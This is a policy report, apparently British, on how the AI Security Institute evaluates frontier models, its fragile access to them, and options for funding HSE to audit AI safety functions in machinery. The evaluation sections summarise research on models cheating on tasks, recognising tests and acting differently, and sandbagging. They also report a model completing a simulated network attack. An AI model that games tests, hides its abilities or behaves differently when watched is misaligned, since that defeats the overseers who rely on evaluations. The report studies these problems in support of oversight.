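According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column that favours the institute, AISI's technical staff have come from universities, AI safety organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many took a pay cut. The column says AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American equivalent gets $10 million. AISI therefore spends about a fifth as much as HSE, but its job is much narrower.

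HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promises AISI an additional £120 million to test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, but it equals nearly two years of AISI's current budget. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget confirmed the sum and gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions.

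### How AISI tests a model before release

AISI and a developer first agree on what AISI may test, how long the testing may last and what AISI may publish. The developer then usually gives AISI remote access to a nearly finished version of the model, sometimes with safeguards switched off to show what the model could do without them. AISI's staff run automated tasks, bring in specialists to try to misuse the model, and report to the developer. The developer decides whether to fix anything and whether to release the model. The public may see a summary, but Mint says that strict non-disclosure agreements bind AISI's staff.

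In April 2026, for example, AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. AISI tested whether the model could break into deliberately vulnerable systems and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at the hardest level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025.

AISI then gave the model a simulated company network to take over. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

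Three successes prove that the model can do this, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also warned that its network had no security staff defending it and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. It also doesn't show whether the model will behave safely when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

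### Why a developer and an outside tester can get different results

One reason a developer's results may differ from AISI's is the effort put into testing. Earlier in 2026 AISI researchers published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models on the same simulated network. Letting a model process 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt instead of 10 million improved its results by up to 59%. A developer that stopped at 10 million could honestly report a much less capable model than AISI would find. The developer and AISI may also have tested different versions of the model, or the same version with different safeguards.

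Testers may also disagree about what counts as success. AISI says a model is "cheating" when it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks the rules it was given, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). AISI's research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models become more capable. A tester who checks only whether the model completed its task may miss the cheating and report a better result than one who reads through what the model did.

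The most awkward problem would be a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and human judges reached 92%. Newer models are probably better at this.

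There is some evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test. The true figure could be higher, because the 13% includes only suspicions that the model put into words. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with suspecting a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

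AISI has also checked whether its own staff could catch a model that deliberately did badly on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. If AISI can't always tell with full access to the models, a regulator that only reads the developer's report has very little chance.

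A camera that detects people cannot recognise a test and behave differently during it, so HSE can mostly ignore this problem for now. It would matter if a large language model gave instructions to a robot or advised the operators of a chemical plant. HSE would then need to compare results from drills with records of ordinary work.

### How AISI nearly lost access to models

AISI's access to models depends on developers' promises. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined this arrangement in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By then, Politico had reported that AISI could not get access to some models before release, and the committee raised this as a concern, according to Computer Weekly.

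Access seems to have improved after that. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic on Mythos (Westminster Brief). "Engaged with" could mean anything from a meeting to weeks of testing.

In September 2026 the press reported that American models were being withheld from British testers. Infosecurity Magazine later stated as fact that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, which goes further than British ministers have confirmed. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

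The episode shows how weak AISI's position is. It could not have ordered Google or OpenAI to hand over a model, and the British government could not have ordered Washington to allow it. Garages, by contrast, cannot decline to bring in cars for the DVSA to retest.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies can decline this help for now. Burnham wants an international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

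### MPs want a regulator as well as a laboratory

A committee of MPs had argued less than two weeks earlier that this was not enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November as HC 689, lists ten gaps in British safeguards for AI, including the lack of any statutory power to access a model and the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims.

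The two gaps need different remedies. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with making a weapon. A power of access would let AISI obtain the model and repeat the test. A duty of verification would require the developer to have someone check the figure, whether or not AISI had the time or interest. With only a power of access, the claim would go unchecked unless AISI chose to test it, much as a robot maker's test score goes unchecked unless HSE asks for the file.

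OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told the committee in October that his company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", and offered this as proof that it took safety seriously (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). This is decent evidence that OpenAI will sometimes cancel a release, but it doesn't show how bad a model has to be before OpenAI or any other company does so. MPs found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to a summary by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law. Former employees also described commercial pressure and contract terms that discourage staff from raising concerns.

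The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament that creates a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification, pause risky training or testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. A material change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

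Keeping the laboratory separate from the regulator has clear benefits. A developer may be more willing to show its worst results to scientists who can't punish it, and AISI can report an inconvenient finding without defending an earlier decision to approve the model. British accident investigators work separately from the aviation and rail regulators for similar reasons.

Testing and enforcement don't have to be separate, however. HSE has both scientists at Buxton and inspectors who prosecute, and nobody seems to think this arrangement is its main problem. A new regulator would also have to hire from the same small pool of people able to understand AISI's evidence. If it hired too few, it would have to accept whatever AISI told it, so it would depend on AISI much as regulators now depend on makers.

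The government would normally reply to the committee within two months, by mid-January 2027. In his statement on 30 November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but did not propose the Bill or the regulator.

### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers have instead turned to a Bill already before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres. On 12 October Narayan promised amendments on serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, pointed out that the government had undertaken only to "consider" and "explore" stronger measures. She said there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's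 AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She also worried that any duty to report incidents might fall on the operators of essential services, as the victims, rather than on the AI companies.

The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says its purpose is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), a critic, reads it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On her account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come within the law.

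If Smith is right, the clause would answer much of Polo's complaint about powers. The complaint about a timetable would remain, because the government still has to consult industry and write secondary legislation. The Bill had not passed by the end of November.

Smith objects that the government introduced such wide powers late, with little time for debate. She also argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and can't risk putting off the foreign ones. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures don't measure how much a power to test would add to the problem. A developer that already lets AISI test its models voluntarily would lose little if testing became compulsory.

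Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments to give AISI statutory powers, and Lord Birt tabled one to create a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government has resisted (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*). Giving AISI its own powers would solve the access problem without a new organisation, but AISI would lose the informality that probably makes some companies willing to talk to it.

None of this would help much with the warehouse robot. The Bill concerns attacks on essential services and failures in them, and a warehouse is unlikely to count as an essential service. A refinery or power station might, so HSE could end up regulating the safety of an AI system there while another authority regulates its security.

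### The EU AI Office has the powers that AISI lacks

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act and has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer. If the documents and information are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can then require changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

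The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, a similar figure to AISI's, but AISI counts only technical staff. The AI Office's staff also write guidance, run funding programmes and promote the use of AI, so the number who could test a frontier model is much smaller. To make up for this, the Commission invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical work on AI risks. The Act also lets it appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations.

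So the EU has strong powers but hires much of its technical expertise from outside, while Britain has a strong laboratory that depends on developers' goodwill. The EU's position is probably easier to improve, because the Office can hire a laboratory but AISI can't give itself legal powers. It may still take the Office some years to build a team as experienced as AISI's, and a developer facing a fine of 3% of turnover will involve its lawyers as well as its engineers.

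### What AISI can do for HSE

HSE's inspectors already have powers to obtain a robot and its technical file, so HSE doesn't have AISI's main problem. The 1974 Act also lets them bring along anyone HSE has authorised, so an AISI specialist could look for leaked test images under HSE's powers without any new law. For machines at work, Britain already has something close to the arrangement the committee wants for frontier models, though HSE and AISI would have to agree to work that way.

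HSE and AISI have already worked together. HSE lists a project called Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications, which AISI supported. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at places such as refineries and chemical plants. The project looked at how AI affects, and is affected by, process safety and the wider safety of major hazard sites, where several systems and people depend on one another. AISI seems to have funded it through its systemic AI safety grants, which offered up to £200,000 each, so the project was probably small.

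An example shows why such a project needs both kinds of expertise. Suppose a chemical plant installs an AI system that sorts alarms for the control room, and it hides 1 in 200 of the alarms that matter. AISI's staff would be good at measuring that rate and at finding strange inputs that raise it. If a reactor overheats once every two years, the system would hide the alarm about once in 400 years. If an operator would spot the temperature on another screen nine times in ten, and a relief valve would work 99 times in 100, an accident should happen about once in 400,000 years.

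But if the operators have come to trust the AI system and no longer look at the other screen, the figure falls to once in 40,000 years, even though the AI system is as accurate as before. Somebody who has spent time in control rooms would know to ask about the other screen. During 2026/27, HSE plans to study how cognitive offloading, its term for people leaving their thinking to a machine, affects human performance in major hazard industries and critical infrastructure.

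AISI's aim also differs from HSE's. It tries to find the most that a model can do, so it gives the model every advantage and counts a few successes as proof. HSE needs to know how often a safety function fails, and a few successes prove almost nothing about that. If the warehouse robot stopped in 10 approaches out of 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. To show that it misses fewer than 0.2% of approaches, a tester would need about 1,500 independent approaches without a miss, including people kneeling, carrying boxes and walking out from behind racking.

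Those trials need a physical test area, whereas AISI does most of its work on computers. One of its simulated networks represents an industrial control system, but AISI uses it to test whether a model can attack the controls, not whether the plant's protective systems would work.

AISI would still be useful to HSE. Its staff know how to search for overlaps between training and test data, and how a developer might unintentionally tune a model to a test. Its evaluation software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use and keeps a detailed log of each run, and such logs are much of what an auditor wants from a robot maker. AISI's experience of negotiating with developers would also help if a robot's maker had built the camera on a large AI company's model.

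If AISI helped HSE to prosecute a robot maker, AISI's findings could end up in court, and the company that supplied the model might be less willing to give AISI early access in future. The two bodies would need to agree in advance which of AISI's information HSE could see. One way to control this would be to have a separate AISI team that worked only for regulators.

AISI also has other priorities. In November it told the Prime Minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that it was highly uncertain (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). An organisation that believes this will not readily move its best people to testing forklift trucks, and it is hard to say it should. Government policy also puts the emphasis on regulators. Narayan said in a written answer in April, reproduced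 on Parallel Parliament, that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that the government would work with regulators to boost their capabilities.

HSE might need only five of AISI's specialists, less than 5% of its technical staff, to audit about 66 products a year. AISI could lend them for a year or two while HSE trained its own. But they would have no experience of how presses are guarded or how workers clear jams, so HSE would have to pair each of them with a machinery inspector.

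## How could regulators build the capacity, and at what cost?

Five AI specialists, each paired with an HSE machinery inspector, would make a team of ten. HSE would have to replace any specialists on loan from AISI when they went back. It could hire its own, share specialists with other regulators, charge makers for the specialists' work, or order makers to pay for outside experts. It could also station evaluators inside companies or learn alongside developers in supervised trials.

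### Hiring specialists

HSE's adverts for other kinds of specialist show the pay and pension it can offer. *Specialist Inspector*, an advert for two occupational hygienists willing to retrain, gives a salary of £55,063 to £66,338. A second advert, for an explosives inspector on £55,063, lists an employer pension contribution of £15,951 a year.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert that closed in September 2026, lists salaries from £65,000 for the most junior researchers to £145,000 for the most senior. Most of the difference comes from a "technical allowance" of between £25,150 and £70,395. Without it, AISI's junior staff would earn less than HSE's inspectors. The allowance doesn't count towards the pension, so the gap in starting pay between AISI and HSE is smaller when pensions are included. Salary and pension together start at about £71,000 for an HSE inspector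 and £76,500 at AISI. One level up, AISI's package starts at about £98,700, above an inspector's maximum of about £85,600.

HSE's scientists earn less than its inspectors. The toxicology posts HSE advertised in April 2024 paid £40,788 to £46,783, and it would struggle to recruit AI specialists at those salaries. AI companies evidently pay more than AISI, since many of AISI's staff took a pay cut to join. However, HSE needs people who can train and test a vision model, who probably cost less to hire than researchers who study the most advanced language models.

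The table estimates the cost of a team of ten from the pay in these two adverts. It uses the middle of each pay band, with AISI's rates for the AI specialists and HSE's for the inspectors, and adds employer's National Insurance at 15% of the part of each salary above £5,000.

| Staff | Salaries | Pension (28.97% of base pay) | National Insurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One senior AI specialist at £110,000 (base £61,620) | £110,000 | £17,851 | £15,750 | £143,601 |
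| Two AI specialists at £90,000 (base £47,355) | £180,000 | £27,437 | £25,500 | £232,937 |
| Two junior AI specialists at £70,000 (base £39,850) | £140,000 | £23,089 | £19,500 | £182,589 |
| Five machinery inspectors at £60,700 | £303,500 | £87,924 | £41,775 | £433,199 |
| **All ten** | £733,500 | £156,301 | £102,525 | £992,326 |

So the team would cost about £1 million a year to employ. Managers, offices, travel and training would add to that. HSE's hourly charge of £188 for dealing with a breach gives a rough upper figure. At that rate, ten people each working 200 days of 7.4 hours would cost £2.8 million, or 0.9% of HSE's annual spending. If the team audited 66 products a year, each audit would cost between £15,000 and £42,000. A physical test area would be extra.

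This option supplies skills and staff time, but HSE may not be able to keep the people. Its chemicals division had to fill three vacancies for every post it added, and a robot company could easily outbid it for a good vision engineer. Paying AISI's rates would help and would add only about £126,000 a year to the team's cost. But an inspector on £60,700 might resent working beside a colleague on £90,000, and HSE would probably need special permission, since AISI advertises its job as outside the government's pay framework for digital staff. Unlike a team of two or three, a team of ten could at least survive losing one or two people while their replacements learned the work.

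### A hub for all regulators

Many regulators have too little AI work to keep a specialist busy. One that needs a single three-week audit a year would use 15 of the specialist's 200 working days. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which would share staff and tools among regulators, train them, and map risks and gaps in the rules. It wanted a politically independent institution to run the hub, with enough authority that regulators would trust it. Regulators would join voluntarily, but with strong incentives. Its interviewees valued the forums regulators already had, but said these met only some of their needs and lacked secure funding.

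Nobody appears to have built the hub in that form. The closest attempt was probably the AI and Digital Hub, which four regulators, including Ofcom and the ICO, ran as a one-year pilot from April 2024 with about £2 million of government money. It answered companies' questions about the rules, but it didn't examine their products.

A hub with 20 AI specialists would cost £2.2 million a year to staff, based on the average cost of the five in the table, about £112,000. Split among 13 regulators, that is about £170,000 each, a little more than one senior specialist costs. AISI could provide the first few people. Five of its staff on salaries of £110,000 would cost about £718,000 a year. HSE could also send inspectors to AISI, which takes people on secondment and has desks in Salford, not far from HSE's headquarters in Bootle.

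A hub would supply skills and shared testing software. It would have no powers of its own, but HSE's inspectors could take its specialists into a factory under the 1974 Act. However, 13 regulators would compete for the same 20 people. If an AI system in a hospital harmed patients, the hub might drop its work on robots for months. Each regulator could avoid this by paying for a fixed number of days of the specialists' time, though the hub would then have fewer people free for an emergency. HSE would still have to provide the machinery inspectors.

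### Charging the makers

HSE also charges by the hour in industries other than chemicals and offshore oil and gas. Its rates from April 2026 include £77 for some work on transporting dangerous goods, £149 for explosives and £253 for wind and marine energy. HSE says it sets the rates to recover the full cost of each kind of work, so that whoever creates a risk pays for regulating it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) similarly recovers nearly all its costs from the nuclear industry.

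A three-week audit of the robot's camera test by a specialist and an inspector would take 222 hours of their combined time. At £188 an hour, the maker would pay about £41,700, which is £83 a robot if it sells 500 and about £2,100 if it sells 20. Hourly charging would also reward a maker that had kept a good log of its tests, because the audit would take less time.

Fees supply only money, which pays for staff time. They also need a legal basis, which HSE lacks for self-certified robots. Parliament could require makers to register every machine model with a learned safety function. If there were 500 models, a £2,000 fee for each would raise the £1 million needed to employ the team. Registration would also give HSE the list of machines it lacks. The government is reviewing product safety law, including how it deals with AI, and HSE plans to take part in 2026/27, so the review would be an obvious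 place to propose registration.

Since HSE's fee for intervention began in 2012, businesses have complained that it gives inspectors a reason to find breaches. A flat registration charge would avoid that problem, because HSE would get the same money whatever the auditors found. But some makers might try to avoid the charge by claiming that their camera only helps with navigation and isn't a safety function. An inspector could test that claim fairly easily by covering the camera and checking whether the robot still stops for people.

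### Experts whom the company pays

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can order an independent review of a firm it is concerned about and make the firm pay. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives it this power and calls the reviewer a "skilled person". According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, the firm usually proposes a reviewer and the FCA approves or rejects the choice. The FCA can also hire the reviewer directly, after comparing candidates' technical ability, resources, conflicts of interest and price. In both cases the FCA decides what the review covers.

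The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* records 31 reviews ordered in the year. Eleven consultancies did all the work. Twelve reviews concerned financial crime and only one technology. The 19 reviews that finished during the year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) gives a total of £624,784 for three of them, so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million.

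A review of the robot's camera would be much smaller than a review of a bank's controls on money laundering. If two consultants each worked for three weeks at £1,500 a day, the maker would pay £45,000. That is about the same as HSE's own fee for the work, but HSE would not have to employ the consultants for the rest of the year.

This option supplies the most components. The reviewer brings skills and testing tools, the company pays, and the regulator can insist on access. HSE can already demand documents, but it would need a new power, like the one the ICO is getting, to order a review without first finding a breach.

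A weakness of the FCA's method is that the firm often appoints its own reviewer, as it did in 26 of the 31 cases in 2025/26 and in all eight from April to June 2026. Auditors in Gujarat who depended on the factories they checked passed many that were over the pollution limit. The FCA's method is safer than Gujarat's old one because the FCA approves the reviewer and sets the questions. HSE could go further and always appoint the reviewer itself, but it would have to run a tender each time.

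HSE would also have to ask good questions. If it asked an honest reviewer only to confirm the camera's score, the reviewer would rerun the test and confirm it, without looking for leaked images. So HSE needs at least a few staff who know where such tests go wrong.

Some nuclear regulators instead use a permanent body of experts, called a technical support organisation. In France this was IRSN, a public institute with about 1,700 staff that examined operators' safety files for the nuclear regulator until the government merged the two in 2025. Such a body gets most of its work from the regulator, so it has little reason to please the companies it examines, but someone has to pay its staff even when there is little work. The British nuclear regulator hires contractors for particular jobs. Adelard has written a route map for regulating AI and putting it into use, in addition to its study of what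 makes AI difficult to assure. For learned safety functions at work, HSE's laboratory at Buxton or a shared hub could act as the support organisation, and either would be cheaper than founding a new institute.

### Evaluators inside companies

In the United States, federal bank regulators station examiners in the offices of the largest banks. These examiners read internal reports as staff write them, sit in on meetings and learn whom to ask. A resident examiner at the robot's maker could have seen developers choose the alarm threshold, and would know how many test runs they had abandoned. An inspector who arrives a year later has to rely on the log, if the developers kept one.

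The two highest levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI companies come close to this, though they don't consider either level feasible yet. One difficulty is that a company would have to let outsiders see its most valuable secrets every day.

Two evaluators at one company, on AISI's £90,000 salary, would cost about £233,000 a year. Placing two at each of 30 robot makers would cost £7 million a year, seven times as much as the team of ten, and most of the evaluators would have little to do between product launches. The arrangement would make more sense at a supplier whose vision software goes into dozens of different machines. Many of these suppliers are abroad, however, and HSE couldn't place evaluators with them without their agreement.

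Resident inspectors can also miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by a unit in its London office, while about 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank. According to press reports, none of them sat with that unit. People who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to see problems as the company does. Regulators can rotate the residents and have a separate team review their conclusions, but both add to the cost. For workplace machinery, occasional unannounced audits would probably find more problems than resident inspectors for the same money.

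### Sandboxes

British regulators have tried sandboxes more than any of the other new options. HSE has run two in construction. Balmforth, in *Smarter Regulatory Sandbox*, describes the second, which lasted three months and explored whether better access to regulations and safety data could help companies comply. Over 30 technology providers showed interest, and HSE chose five challenges:

- Comet tested whether machine learning could compare companies' safety performance with published good practice. Structured audit records proved more reliable for this than incident reports.
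- Evercam used a general-purpose AI assistant to look for unsafe working in site camera footage. It did better at spotting trends than at detecting objects, such as whether workers wore protective equipment, and a person had to check its findings.
- Navatech gave an AI assistant HSE's own data, and its accuracy rose from 88% to 94%. It has since won two industry contracts.
- Vita tried out an app that looks for signs of fatigue in workers. HSE says the trial validated the app but gives no figures.
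- Plix worked on automatic checks that a site complies with the rules, and found that the industry needs common data standards first.

HSE learned something useful about the technology, but the sandbox was not a test of safety claims. To join, a company needed evidence that people wanted its product and an outline of the financial return. The 94% has the same weakness as the robot's 99.8%, since Balmforth's slides omit how many questions the assistant answered and who marked them. Evercam's result is the most relevant to learned safety functions, because recognising a hard hat is similar to recognising a person, and the assistant did worse on hard hats.

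The nuclear regulators have gone further in working out how to judge evidence. ONR's *End of project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023) describes a first trial with the Environment Agency, on a robot-operated glovebox and on using AI to support claims about whether structures are sound. A second trial ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, including HSE (ONR, 2026). They looked at AI that finds defects in X-ray images of welds, and AI that sorts intermediate-level radioactive waste from low-level waste.

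ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how regulators and companies held short online workshops, then met for a day on each application and went through a mock safety argument. The argument had three main claims: that the requirements are properly defined, that the system meets them at first, and that it will go on meeting them. For each claim, the participants asked what evidence it would need and whether anyone was likely to have it.

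The weld application shows why that was worth doing. Nuclear welders make few defective welds, so an AI system has few images of defects to learn from. The developers have to decide at the outset whether to borrow images from other industries or make artificial ones, and a regulator can ask at that point whether artificial cracks look like real ones. The group also found that suppliers may refuse to hand over training data or performance figures, citing intellectual property. It concluded that the regulator and the operator both need people who understand the AI and its use. It found no basic conflict between the proposals and nuclear law, but the safety of either system depended on details that didn't yet exist.

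Nobody in the nuclear sandbox tested a working system, and ONR says the findings are not a formal regulatory position. The grant was £260,000, or £130,000 for each of the two applications, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*. Companies paid their own costs. ONR's bid for the money, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), budgeted for its own specialists, a contractor with AI expertise, and the time and travel of other regulators such as HSE. ONR noted that covering the other regulators' costs was optional but would help to ensure that they came. It concluded afterwards that such projects need dedicated funding.

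The medicines regulator's AI Airlock is the only one of the three that directly compared a maker's test with real use. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), 51 developers applied for the second phase and seven got in. One was Tortus AI, whose software listens to a medical consultation and writes the notes. In virtual tests, a guardrail designed to stop people manipulating the software into doing things outside its purpose significantly reduced out-of-scope material. It had no significant effect on data from real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the software. A second mechanism, which removes statements the software has made up, worked in both settings.

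The maker's test of the guardrail was honest and accurate, but it measured a danger that hardly arose in practice. The robot's maker could make the same mistake by testing its camera on people who leap out in front of it, when the real danger is someone kneeling still. The Airlock also found out-of-scope material in about 39% of notes from real use without active guardrails and 20% with them, so doctors still had a lot to catch. Participants warned that doctors may check less carefully as they come to trust the software, which would weaken the main backup to the guardrails.

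Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the second phase of the Airlock for the MHRA. Participants liked the open discussion, but some found the workshops too theoretical. The programme allowed six months for testing, but technical experts wanted 6 to 12. The most consistent complaint was that the work hadn't yet led to clear guidance. The MHRA now has £1.2 million a year for the Airlock until 2029, or about £170,000 a product if it takes seven products each year. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* says the third phase will look at how devices are monitored after sale.

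Sandboxes give a regulator some skills and access to products whose makers volunteer them, but no lasting money or powers. The main objections are that the makers who volunteer are seldom the ones a regulator most needs to check, and that regulators who spend months helping a product along may go easy on it later. ONR guards against such leniency by having an independent team make any later decision about a real application. HSE could do the same, and use sandboxes to develop test methods instead of approving products. It is already exploring an innovation hub with industry that would use a sandbox approach. In a first project, HSE could invite several makers to bring their cameras to one test area, have volunteers kneel, carry boxes and step out from behind racking, and compare the results with the makers' own scores.

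### Which combinations cover all five components?

The table shows what each option would add to HSE's current powers and staff. The costs cover staff only, except for the FCA's reviews and the sandboxes.

| Option | Skills | Access to systems and data | Testing tools | Time and money | Legal powers | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team of ten | Yes | No | Only if HSE also builds a test area | Staff time, from the public budget | No | £1 million a year |
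| Shared hub of 20 | Yes, on loan | No | Software | Staff time, from the public budget | No | £2.2 million a year among all regulators |
| Fees and registration | No | A list of machines | No | Yes | Yes, with a new law | Makers pay |
| Reviews by skilled persons | Yes, hired | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a new law | Makers pay; the FCA's average £2.5 million, but a camera review perhaps £45,000 |
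| Technical support organisation | Yes | No | Yes | Staff time, from the public budget | No | Depends on size |
| Resident evaluators | Some | Yes, at a few companies | No | No | Only if a law requires companies to admit them | £233,000 a year for each company |
| Sandboxes | Some | Volunteers only | Some | Temporary grants | No | £130,000 to £170,000 for each application or product |

Two combinations would cover all five components. In the first, HSE would employ the team of ten, build a test area, and pay for both through a registration scheme. The law establishing the scheme would also need to require makers to keep their training data or obtain it from their suppliers. This combination would suit HSE if learned safety functions became common, because the team would then have enough work.

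In the second option, HSE would employ a core of four people and order reviews from outside experts it appointed itself. One senior AI specialist, another specialist on £90,000 and two machinery inspectors would cost about £430,000 a year. They would choose which machines to examine, write the questions and repeat a few of the reviews to check the reviewers. Staff would cost HSE less than half as much as in the first option, and the scheme could expand or shrink with the number of machines. But it would depend on a market of reviewers that is still small, and some reviewers would be working for the makers at the same time. The duty to keep training data would be just as necessary as in the first option.

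Without new legislation, HSE could hire the core of four, borrow specialists from AISI or a hub, and run a sandbox on detecting people. Together with its existing powers to seize a robot and demand the technical file, these steps would give it skills, some testing tools and access to whatever the maker had kept. Taxpayers would pay the whole cost, and HSE would still have to find the machines itself.
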